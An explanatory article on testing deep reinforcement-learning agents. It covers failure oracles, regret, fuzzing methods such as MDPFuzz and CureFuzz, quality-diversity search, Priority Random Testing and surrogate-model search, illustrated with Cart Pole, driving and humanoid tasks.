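# Testing deep reinforcement-learning agents: searching for difficult states and probing decisions

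## Agents, failures and faulty decisions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to drive simulated cars, keep simulated bodies upright, steer robot arms and play games. Engineers can learn very little about how an agent will behave in a new situation by reading its network's numerical weights, so they test the agent before they rely on it, usually in a simulator.

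Testing takes two broad forms. In state search, testers look for situations in which the agent fails, such as a road shape that leads to a crash. In decision probing, they check whether different choices by the agent would have done better. The two forms can rank the same situations quite differently, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### The agent and its environment

The standard account of an agent comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. At each time step, the agent receives the current state of its environment and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, along with the new state. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and joints.

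A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop mathematically. It consists of sets of states, actions and rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

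Cart Pole is a small example that testing researchers often use. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) lists the environments that recur in the testing literature, and Cart Pole appears in the most papers, with twelve. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart along a track. Gymnasium, a widely used library of such tasks, gives the details on its *Cart Pole* page. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push left or right with a fixed force, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when 500 steps have passed. At the start, the simulator draws all four state values at random between −0.05 and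 0.05, so the pole begins almost still and within three degrees of upright.

One such run, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written π, and it stays fixed during testing. The return is the total reward collected in an episode. Often the sum discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

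With γ = 0.99, a reward received a hundred steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. Without discounting, the return in Cart Pole is the number of steps the agent kept the pole up.

Two functions express how good a situation is. V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in s, whatever π would have chosen, and then follows π. If the pole leans to the right, and a push to the right leads to 480 further steps on average while a push to the left leads to 30, those two numbers are the Q-values of the two actions. V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a) are the highest values that any policy could reach.

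### Test cases, oracles and failures

A test of ordinary software pairs an input with a rule for judging the output. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) apply this to agents in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*. Their test case consists of a starting state and a key that fixes every pseudo-random draw the simulator will make. Running the policy from that state produces a trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards. The oracle is a function that takes the trajectory and returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. If the key is fixed and the policy always takes its most likely action, the same test gives the same result every time. If the key is not fixed, a starting state has a probability of failure instead of a single result.

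A test case here is an environment configuration, not a single input to the network. For a driving agent, it might include the shape of the road and the positions of other cars. In Cart Pole, the tester chooses only the starting configuration, and the network then receives a new input at every step, up to 500 in one test. Lin and colleagues require that the tester change nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic.

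A failure is an episode whose outcome violates the oracle, whatever the cause. The oracle need not follow the reward. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate functional faults, where the agent enters an unsafe state, from reward faults, where it collects less reward than some threshold. An episode with a functional fault can still have a high return, since a driverless car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and collect more reward. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, use the term "optimality issue" for the opposite case, where behaviour is harmless but wasteful, such as a robot arm that does its job with unnecessary energy.

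### What average return leaves out

Researchers usually evaluate an agent by running it on random episodes and averaging the return. This measures typical performance well, but a rare failure hardly changes the average. For example, a Cart Pole agent that reaches 500 steps in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and drops the pole after 100 steps in the remaining one has an average return of 499.6. The returns from the successful episodes don't reveal the risk either because, as Lin and colleagues point out, these episodes all earn exactly the same reward, however close the pole came to falling.

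Counting failures directly is better, but it takes a great many episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least about 1/ε episodes to have any confidence that the failure rate is below ε. In their example, one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so a car maker would have to drive at least that far to find out whether its car is worth selling. In simulation, a humanoid agent that they trained to stand without falling failed about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no failures. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. By the end of the random evaluation, 36 had never failed, so the tester had no grounds for choosing among those 36.

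Even when testing finds no failures, statistics can put an upper bound on the failure probability. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, compute an exact bound from N independent episodes with k failures. When k is zero, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is 1 − δ^(1/N), which is close to ln(1/δ)/N. One of their policies completed its task in all 10,000 episodes, and after a correction for testing several conditions at once, the bound was still 0.0004. This is equivalent to one failure in 2,500 episodes, more than forty times the humanoid's rate.

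Choosing an agent by its average return can also mean choosing the one that fails most often. GS and colleagues ran four policies on a task in which a simulated robot must reach a goal, with slight noise in its motors. They counted an episode as a failure if the robot missed the goal or went over a safety budget. The policy with the highest mean reward, 26.99, also had the highest failure rate, 12.1 per cent. A policy trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour had a mean reward of only 21.72 but failed in 3.1 per cent of episodes. Each policy came from a single training run, so the result is only weak evidence about the training methods in general.

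### Avoidable failures and regret

Some failures are not the policy's fault. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, contrast a crash in which an object runs into the car and no driving could have prevented it with one in which the car accelerates towards a wall. Only the second is avoidable, meaning that another policy would have prevented it from the same state. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, base their whole framework on this distinction and count a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from it. They observe that earlier researchers had looked for failures without checking whether they were avoidable, which makes sense only where every failure is avoidable by design.

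An agent's regret in a state s is the best expected outcome achievable from s minus the expected outcome the agent achieves, V∗(s) − V^π(s). If an episode is worth 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, regret is the agent's failure probability from s minus the lowest failure probability any policy could reach.

An invented example shows how this affects a list of test results. Suppose random gusts push the pole in Cart Pole, so episodes from the same starting state can end well or badly. A tester considers three starting states. In A, the pole is nearly upright. In B, it leans close to the limit and is swinging outwards. In C, it leans moderately and the cart is near the end of the track.

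| Starting state | Failure probability, agent | Failure probability, best possible policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

State search ranks the states by the agent's failures, in the order B, C, A, while ranking by regret gives C, A, B. In a hundred episodes from each state, the agent would fail about 120 times on average, 80 of them from B. The best possible policy would still fail about 86 times, again with 80 from B. The agent's own decisions account for the other 34 failures, 25 from C and 9 from A.

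State B is dangerous, but the agent's decisions there are not at fault, because the pole falls four times out of five whatever controls the cart. The operator still needs to know about B. The remedy is to keep the cart from entering B, and further training on episodes that start there would not help. In the extreme case, no sequence of actions passes the test, and Betten and colleagues note that such a test case gives no information about the quality of the policy.

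Testers can almost never fill in the column for the best possible policy. He and colleagues stress that in most environments that call for deep reinforcement learning, the optimum is unknown or too hard to analyse. But a tester can find a policy that does better than the agent's. If a rival agent fails in only 12 per cent of episodes from C, the regret at C is at least 0.18, even though nobody knows the best policy's figure of 0.05. He and colleagues use a rival in this way, comparing returns from the same starting state. They assume that the agent and the environment are both deterministic, so one run with a higher return is enough to show that the rival does better from that state. With random gusts, the comparison would take many runs.

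### From a bad state to a faulty decision

Regret is a property of a state and does not identify which action was the mistake. Jain and colleagues describe a car that turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates towards a wall. A better policy starting from the corner would have avoided the crash, so the corner has positive regret even though the turn was not a mistake. They define a fault more narrowly, as a state and the action taken there, where some policy is certain to stay safe from that state but the action can lead to a state from which no policy is certain to stay safe.

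A faulty decision is an action with a worse expected outcome than another available action. The expected outcome depends on which policy chooses the later actions. If an ideal policy takes over, the loss from action a in state s is V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a). If the agent continues, the comparison is between Q^π(s, a) and Q^π(s, a′) for some other action a′. The two standards can give different results, since an action may lead to a state from which an ideal policy would recover but the agent would not.

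Under the ideal standard, if an episode has a time limit and the state includes the time left, the regret at the start equals the expected sum of the losses V∗ − Q∗ over all the agent's subsequent decisions. The regret of 0.25 at C might therefore come from one terrible push or from twenty-five slightly poor ones, and a tester who knows only the total cannot tell which. At B the sum is zero, so none of the agent's decisions from there on incurs a loss. If the agent had steered the cart into B from a safer state, the faulty decision would have come before B, and the regret would show at that earlier state.

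### Two senses of decision probing

A tester can examine a decision by changing the action and observing the outcome. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) describes a method that replaces the policy's choice in some states with a default action, and uses the resulting runs to find the states where the policy's decisions matter most. The default might be "proceed in the same direction" for a navigating agent, or a random action if there is no more natural choice. In state C, a tester might force the first push to the left and then hand control back to the agent. If failures drop from 30 per cent to 20, the original push was a faulty decision, and the tester can tell this without knowing the ideal policy. If failures rise to 90 per cent, the original push was important, and better than the alternative.

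The other way is to change the situation and watch the action, or the behaviour that follows from it. This needs a metamorphic relation, a rule for how behaviour in one situation should relate to behaviour in a changed version of it. Cart Pole has an obvious one. Its physics is the same in a mirror, so if all four numbers describing the state change sign, the better push changes sides. An agent that pushes right in both of two mirrored states has made a faulty decision in exactly one of them, unless pushing left and pushing right are equally good.

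Other relations compare whole episodes. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool, reports a check on a Cart Pole policy that counts a bug when the policy fails from one starting state but succeeds from a harder one. A start is considered easier if the pole's angle is smaller. The check found more than 100 bugs. How convincing this result is depends on whether the failed starts really are easier, and a smaller angle does not guarantee that. If a pole leans left while swinging right, the lean slows the swing, so reducing the angle may make the start harder.

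*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) reports a navigation case that is harder to dispute. A household agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when its instructions added an intermediate stop. The second route also reaches the toilet, so the first was at least 254 steps longer than necessary.

State search and decision probing differ from adversarial attacks, which add noise to the agent's observations. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that such attacks often produce unrealistic states and measure robustness to disturbance more than compliance with requirements. Both methods also differ from mutation testing, which introduces faults deliberately. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) evaluate a set of tests rather than an agent. They insert bugs modelled on developers' real mistakes into the training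 program and check whether the tests can distinguish agents trained with the bugs from those trained without them.

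## Searching for starting conditions that make an agent fail

State search is usually a form of fuzzing. In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer makes small changes to earlier inputs, such as flipping a few bits in a file, and checks whether the software crashes. A fuzzer for agents changes environment configurations instead. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced the first such fuzzer that needs no access to the network's internals or the simulator's rules. Several later methods keep its basic loop and change one or two steps.

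### The fuzzing loop

The fuzzer works from a stock of configurations known as the corpus, and each configuration in the corpus is a seed. MDPFuzz fills the corpus with random configurations and then repeats five steps until time runs out:

1. Choose a seed. Every seed has a weight, its energy, and the chance of choosing it is its energy divided by the total energy of the corpus.
2. Alter the seed slightly at random, and check that the result is a legal configuration.
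3. Run the agent from the altered configuration, recording the return and the sequence of states.
4. Score the run. The oracle checks for a failure, and the fuzzer compares the return and the states with those of earlier runs.
5. Keep or discard the altered configuration. If the agent failed, it goes on the list of results. If the agent passed, it joins the corpus only when its score makes it worth altering again.

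One agent that Pang and colleagues tested drives a car in CARLA, a city traffic simulator. A configuration here consists of the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, including the agent's own, and step 2 adds small random amounts to these numbers. An episode lasts 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving. In twelve hours, the fuzzer tried about 3,500 altered configurations. Two hours of random sampling beforehand had produced only one collision, so the choice of seeds matters a lot.

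The fuzzer changes only the start of the episode, because rearranging the scene halfway through would make other cars jump from place to place. Pang and colleagues also checked whether isolated odd actions are worth looking for. They ran the driving agent from 1,000 random starts and forced the steering fully left or fully right at randomly chosen steps. No run ended in a collision when one step in a hundred was forced, and 11.5 per cent did when half were. Because the agent recovers from most odd actions, their oracle counts only collisions as failures.

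They also try to exclude starts that no policy could survive. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses a course of steps, pits and stumps, they keep the first stretch flat and put flat ground between obstacles.

### Low return and sensitive seeds

The return is the most obvious guide to where failures might be. A driving agent loses reward for collisions, running red lights and speeding, so a lower return suggests that the agent is closer to serious trouble. MDPFuzz keeps a passing configuration if its return is lower than that of the seed it came from. Over many rounds, the search can move, for instance, from a start with a return of 90 to one with 75, then one with 50, and finally to a crash.

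The energy of a seed in MDPFuzz is its sensitivity, which measures how much the return changes when the start changes a little. The fuzzer runs the agent from the seed and again from a slightly shifted copy, and computes

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

where r and r′ are the two returns and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the shift. Suppose a shift of size 0.5 lowers the return from 90 to 60 at one seed and from 90 to 88 at another. The sensitivities are 60 and 4, so the fuzzer will choose the first seed fifteen times as often. The reasoning is that a small change which already affects the outcome strongly may, with another small change, lead to a failure. The price is at least one additional episode for every seed that enters the corpus.

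### Measuring how unfamiliar an episode is

A search guided only by the return can stop finding new failures. Pang and colleagues saw this with a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Using the return alone, the fuzzer found almost nothing new after four hours and soon ran out of seeds to alter. MDPFuzz therefore also keeps a passing configuration if the episode went through an unfamiliar sequence of states, whatever its return. With this rule, the fuzzer found 37 more crashes in the following eight hours.

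To decide what is unfamiliar, MDPFuzz estimates how probable the new sequence is, given all the sequences it has kept so far. Under the Markov assumption, the probability of a whole sequence breaks up into a chain of single steps:

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Each fraction is the probability of the next state given the current one. The fuzzer therefore needs only two estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states, however long the episode is. It uses a Gaussian mixture model for both, which describes data points as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters. A low value means that few earlier episodes resembled this one.

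Pang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a threshold of 0.01. A new sequence has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer keeps the configuration and updates both models with the new states. This raises the density around that sequence to 0.048, which is above the threshold, so the fuzzer discards similar later episodes unless they lower the return.

Measuring the distance from the new sequence to every old one, instead of using mixture models, took 54 seconds with 1,000 sequences in the corpus. The mixture models took a quarter of a second regardless of corpus size, but that figure is for states described by 17 numbers, and larger states can take far longer. When Lin and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on Humanoid, a simulated walking body with many joints, analysing a single test took about 553 seconds. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than twelve days, so they switched off the familiarity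 check for that task. How much the check helps is also uncertain, because Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that a replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), often got better results from simpler rules.

CureFuzz replaces the mixture models with a pair of small neural networks. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, took the idea from a technique that encourages agents to explore during training. The first network, the target, has random weights that never change, so its output for a given state is an arbitrary set of numbers with no meaning for the task. The second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for every state the agent passes through. The novelty of a state s is the predictor's error:

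novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

where T(s) and P(s) are the outputs of the target and the predictor. After training on many similar states, the predictor makes only small errors on them. On a state unlike any of these, its error tends to be large. The novelty of an episode is the average over its states, and CureFuzz keeps a passing configuration if this average exceeds a fixed threshold or if the return is lower than the original seed's.

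CureFuzz also changes how the fuzzer chooses seeds. The energy of a seed is

e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is its return, i is its novelty, and α, β and γ are scaling factors. The last quantity, d, comes from a second run with a slightly shifted start and is the distance between the final states of the two runs. A seed can thus earn a high energy through a low return, an unfamiliar episode or an outcome that changes easily. This is the published design, but when Lin and colleagues examined the released code, they found settings that did not match the paper's formulas.

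MDPFuzz and CureFuzz both evaluate an episode after it finishes. SeqDivFuzz, the third fuzzer of this type, evaluates it while it is still running and stops it early if it looks redundant. According to Kang and colleagues, it compares the states so far with a sample of stored "golden" sequences and uses a voting rule to decide whether to continue. The comparison uses a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through identical copies of one network to estimate how similar they are. Stopping early frees simulator time for other seeds, although the comparisons take considerable time. It can also miss failures, because an episode may look familiar for a long time and go wrong late. In Cart Pole, for example, a cart may keep its pole upright for hundreds of steps while drifting slowly towards the end of the track.

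### Keeping the worst case of each kind of behaviour

A developer learns little more from fifty crashes of the same kind than from one. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) therefore organise the search around the agent's behaviour, using a family of methods called quality-diversity optimisation. Robotics researchers normally use these methods to find many different policies that do a task well. Mazouni and colleagues instead keep the policy fixed, vary the configuration and look for the worst results.

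The tester first picks two measurements that describe an episode. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, these are the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. In Taxi, they are the number of actions the agent needs to pick up a passenger and the number it then needs to drop the passenger off. In Bipedal Walker, they are the robot's average distance from the goal and its average body angle.

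The two numbers define a grid, here of 50 by 50 cells, and every episode belongs in one cell. An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the grid. It runs the agent from 1,000 random configurations, then repeatedly picks configurations from the grid, alters them and runs the agent again. It stores each configuration in the cell where its episode belongs, and each cell keeps only the configuration with the lowest return so far. If two starts in Lunar Lander both end with a slow touchdown just left of the pad, one with a return of 180 and the other with a return of −40, the grid keeps the one with −40. A configuration with a return of 100 that leads to a fast touchdown far to the right belongs in a different cell, so it isn't compared with either.

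MAP-Elites keeps failing configurations in its grid and can alter them again, whereas MDPFuzz and CureFuzz set them aside. Keeping them works well for finding more failures near a known one, but the search can use up its budget there. Lin and colleagues observed that once the search finds a failing configuration, it concentrates on altering that configuration, and in Cart Pole it missed a group of failures elsewhere.

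Whether two behaviours count as different depends on the two numbers used to describe them. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in which the craft first touched down at many different places, but these episodes ended in similar states. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the agent often went on to hit the same edge of the landscape. A tester would therefore count many failures when comparing how the craft lands, but might count only one when comparing what it finally hits.

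They also tried Novelty Search, an older quality-diversity method that ignores the return. It scores an episode by its average distance to the three most similar earlier episodes, measured by the two descriptive numbers. The argument for it is that an oracle only shows whether a run passed or failed, not how close a passing run came to failing. However, the search then depends entirely on how well the tester chose the two numbers. In a later article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues use the randomness of repeated runs to define a behaviour space that needs no task-specific design.

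### Sampling configurations from a diffusion model

*Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generates configurations with a diffusion model instead of altering seeds. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise, step by step, into examples that resemble its training data, which here are environment configurations. The tester generates a batch, runs the agent from each configuration and checks how much the final state differs from earlier final states. Further training then shifts the model towards configurations that lead to new final states. The model's weights therefore hold what the search has learned so far, which a fuzzer would keep in a corpus.

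Comparing episodes by their final states alone takes little computation, but He, Yang and colleagues object that this ignores the hundreds of states that came before. Two episodes that end in the same state count as similar even if the agent got there in very different ways.

Li and colleagues present the generator as a way to ensure that test cases are valid. But when Lin and colleagues used it, its training failed to converge and it produced configurations outside the permitted range. They moved these to the nearest boundary, as the generator's developers advised, which may partly explain why the generated tests cluster at the edges. He, Yang and colleagues also found that, in a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, most of the failures this method found were near the limits of the allowed positions.

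### When every passing run has the same return

In Cart Pole, all passing runs have the same return, so every part of the loop that relies on the return stops working. MDPFuzz never keeps a passing altered configuration for having a lower return than a passing seed, because the two returns are equal. A seed's sensitivity is zero whenever the agent also passes from the shifted copy. If this holds for the whole corpus, every seed has zero energy, and the formula for choosing among them divides zero by zero. In a MAP-Elites grid, passing configurations tie, so only a failing one can beat the configuration already in a cell.

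The familiarity measures still lead the fuzzer to new state sequences. But a new sequence isn't necessarily closer to a failure, so nothing guides the search toward failures.

The return in Mountain Car is useful because it measures how close a successful run came to failing. An underpowered car in a valley has to swing back and forth until it can climb the right-hand hill, and the agent loses one point per step. In the version that Lin and colleagues used, the agent fails if it needs more than 200 steps, so a run that succeeds after 190 steps has a return of −190 and was ten steps from failing. In Cart Pole, the return only shows how quickly a failing agent dropped the pole, which a tester learns only after finding a failure.

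Lin and colleagues plotted the returns of well-trained agents across the range of starting configurations. In Mountain Car, passing runs with low returns surround the failures, so a search that moves toward lower returns will reach them. In Lunar Lander, the return varies, but following it downward would lead the search to the wrong place, because many passing runs from the middle of the range have low returns while the failures are elsewhere. In Humanoid, some failures are next to runs with middling returns, and others are surrounded by runs with high returns. A tester can make a similar plot from random runs before choosing a method. In Cart Pole, even a few passing runs would show that the return is a poor guide to failures.

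### Filling the widest gap first

Lin and colleagues' method, Priority Random Testing (PRT, also called Prior Random Testing in their paper), does not use the return. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that failures and passes each tend to cluster, so the next test should be far from the tests that have already passed. This idea comes from adaptive random testing, an older technique for ordinary software. The second is that an agent is more likely to fail where the task is harder, and that people can often tell from the task itself where that is.

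The first idea is easy to carry out when there is only one setting to vary. Suppose the setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap between tests is 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest test. The end of the range, 1, is 0.3 from the nearest test, so PRT picks 1. In the next round, PRT picks 0.5, because it is still 0.2 from the nearest test, while 0.85, the middle of the new gap between 0.7 and 1, is 0.15 away.

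This calculation favours the ends of the range. The middle of a gap is half the gap's width from the neighbour on each side, while an untested end is the full width of its gap from its only neighbour. An untested end therefore has the greater distance unless some inner gap is more than twice as wide as the gap at that end. This suits tasks like Cart Pole, where the most difficult starts have the cart, the pole or their speeds at the edge of the permitted range.

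PRT then adds some randomness, since the emptiest point may not be the best one to test. In an inner gap, the new value is

middle of the gap ± |1 − 2θ|^λ × half the width of the gap

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that also decides the direction. The tester chooses λ, called the confidence. With λ = 1, the new value can land anywhere in the gap with equal probability. Lin and colleagues use λ = 20, which puts it within a tenth of the half-width from the middle in about 89 per cent of cases. In the gap from 0.3 to 0.7, this means between 0.48 and 0.52. At the ends of the range, the same formula keeps the new value close to the boundary.

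Most tasks have several settings, which makes finding the point farthest from all earlier tests computationally intractable. PRT therefore chooses one setting at a time. It finds the largest gap in each setting, measured as a fraction of that setting's range, and fixes a value for the setting whose gap is largest. Before moving to the next setting, it drops all earlier tests except those closest to the value it just fixed.

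An example with two settings shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose both settings range from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). The first setting has two equally wide gaps, and PRT picks the midpoint of the first, 0.25. It then keeps only the two tests nearest to 0.25 in the first setting, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Their second values are 0 and 0.5, and the value farthest from both is 1, so the new test is (0.25, 1), in the empty region near the corner (0, 1). If PRT chose the second setting the same way as the first, the new test would be (0.25, 0.25), on the same diagonal as the earlier tests, and the corners at (0, 1) and (1, 0) would remain untested.

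The share of tests that PRT keeps each time is (n + 1)^(−1/M), for n earlier tests and M settings. With 80 earlier tests in Cart Pole, which has four settings, PRT keeps a third each time. It uses all 80 tests to choose the first value, about 27 to choose the second, about 9 to choose the third and about 3 to choose the fourth.

### What the tester must know beforehand

PRT tests the edges of each range first, but the hardest starts are not always there. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley with no speed, which is close to the middle of both the position and speed ranges. In such cases, the tester applies a mapping that moves the edges to the middle. For a setting t between 0 and 1, the mapping changes t to 0.5 − t in the lower half and to 1.5 − t in the upper half, so 0 and 1 both become 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0. The tests remain evenly spread because the mapping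 only reverses each half.

Lin and colleagues predicted the hardest starts in four tasks and also mapped where their agents failed:

| Task | What the tester sets | Predicted hardest starts | Where the agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of the pole | All four at their limits | On the left side of the range |
| Lunar Lander | Initial push on the craft, in two directions | Strongest push | Towards one corner of the range |
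| Mountain Car | Position and velocity of the car | Position −0.5, velocity 0 | Around position −0.3, velocity 0 |
| Humanoid | 47 small offsets from a standing pose | All offsets at their limits | Mainly towards two opposite corners, in the two settings where failures cluster most |

The predictions are only roughly right about where the agents fail. In Mountain Car the failures are off-centre, so the first tests are in the wrong place. Cart Pole is symmetrical, so no one could have predicted from the task alone that this agent would fail on the left and not on the right. The limits also vary in difficulty depending on which way the pole is swinging.

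To use PRT, a tester needs the lowest and highest value of each setting, a judgement about which values make the task hardest, and a level of confidence in that judgement. If the permitted configurations don't form a simple box, the tester can draw a larger box around them and discard the points outside the permitted set. The hardest starts must still be solvable, which Lin and colleagues checked with separate agents.

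PRT needs only the oracle's verdict from each episode. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz need the states and the return, and quality-diversity search also uses the agent's actions. PRT doesn't use the verdict to choose the next test, so a tester can list all the configurations before running the agent. However, when a test uncovers a failure, PRT doesn't search for more failures nearby. Lin and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that do.

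The hints from the task seem to carry over from one agent to another. Lin and colleagues trained three agents, each with a different algorithm, for each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, and ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent. Within a task, the agents had blocks of failures in the region that the task suggested. They also had isolated failures elsewhere, which PRT can find only by covering the whole range evenly, and this takes many more tests. Lin and colleagues did not try to map failures this way for Humanoid. It has 47 settings, and testing every combination of just their two extreme values would take 2⁴⁷ tests, about 140 trillion.

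## Predicting failures with learned models

Simulator runs take up most of the testing time in state search. Pang and colleagues' fuzzer ran only about one driving test every twelve seconds. A surrogate, a learned model that predicts a test's outcome, can score a configuration in about a millisecond, so the tester can score thousands of candidates and run the agent only on the few that look most likely to fail.

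Training data for the surrogate is hard to find because it must include failures, and a well-trained agent produces very few. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained fell so rarely that collecting 100 failures would take about 11 million episodes, compared with only about 300,000 to train the agent.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues use the failures that happened during training. An agent fails often early in training, and the training program can record each starting configuration with its outcome. The researchers train a network on this record to estimate the probability of failure, given a configuration and a description of the agent at the time. The description consists of the training iteration and, for agents that explore by adding random noise to their actions, the amount of noise.

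Learning from the failures of earlier versions of the agent works only if those failures are related to the finished agent's. In an idealised case, the failure probability is a product, g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how difficult configuration x is and h how weak version θ of the agent is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished agent, it provides failures for learning g at 1,000 times the rate. A poor estimate of h for the finished agent doesn't affect the search, because h multiplies every configuration's score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But if the finished agent has a weakness that no earlier version showed, the training data contains no examples of it.

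To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of random configurations, runs the agent on the one the predictor rates most dangerous, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. Drawing new batches keeps the tester from getting stuck on a configuration that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous. With a perfect predictor, it would be best to run the single most dangerous configuration repeatedly.

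Across five humanoid agents, the guided search took a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For driving agents, the medians were 5 and about 1,000. In the median humanoid case, random testing would take 77 hours to find a failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also replayed the configurations in which the agent had failed during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid, and for one agent none of the recorded failures happened again.

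The predictor that guides the search for dangerous configurations can also help estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use, which the search alone doesn't show. The tester draws ordinary configurations at random and runs each one with probability √f, where f is its predicted failure probability. Each failure counts 1/√f times to make up for skipped configurations. For example, a configuration with f = 0.04 has a one-in-five chance of being run, and a failure there counts five times. To get the estimated failure rate, the tester multiplies the average count per run by the average of √f over ordinary configurations.

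The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, provided that f is never zero where the agent can fail. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. But if the agent fails often in a configuration with a very low f, the tester will rarely run that configuration, so most estimates will be too low.

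### Searching for a high predicted failure

Choosing the best of a random batch works only if the batch contains a dangerous configuration. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, instead alter configurations step by step to raise the predicted probability of failure. They tested their tool, Indago, on three tasks that later studies also use:

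- **Parking:** a car must reach a target slot without hitting parked cars. The configuration sets the target, the occupied slots, and the car's starting position and heading.
- **Humanoid:** a two-legged body must stay upright for 300 steps. The configuration consists of 47 small changes to its starting posture and joint speeds.
- **DonkeyCar:** a car steers by camera along a track without leaving the road. The configuration is a list of twelve commands that describe the track.

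Indago's surrogate is a small neural-network classifier that maps a configuration to a failure probability. It learns from the configurations in the agent's training log, each labelled "pass" or "fail". An untrained agent fails in almost every configuration, so Biagiola and Tonella drop the earliest 10 to 50 per cent of logged episodes, depending on the task.

The search resembles the fuzzing loop, but it uses the classifier instead of the simulator. In hill climbing, the search makes several altered copies of a configuration, moves to the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats until time runs out. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of configurations and also swaps parts between pairs of them. Both can start from failures in the training log. Indago decides what to alter by calculating how much a small change in each setting affects the prediction. For example,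 if changing the starting heading of the agent's own car raises the prediction most, the search changes the heading further. The search outputs one configuration after 5 to 30 seconds, and the agent runs in the simulator only after that.

The average numbers of failures in 100 tests were:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring configuration in a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
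| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but in DonkeyCar nearly all of them followed similar trajectories. Hill climbing found fewer but more varied failures, so Biagiola and Tonella prefer it.

These results came from rather inaccurate classifiers. In held-out data, only 24 per cent of the configurations that the Parking classifier flagged as failures had failed, and it missed 83 per cent of the failures. The figures for DonkeyCar were similar, and those for Humanoid were better. Such a classifier can still guide a search if it indicates which changes make failure more likely. But the search will probably miss the same kinds of failure that the classifier misses.

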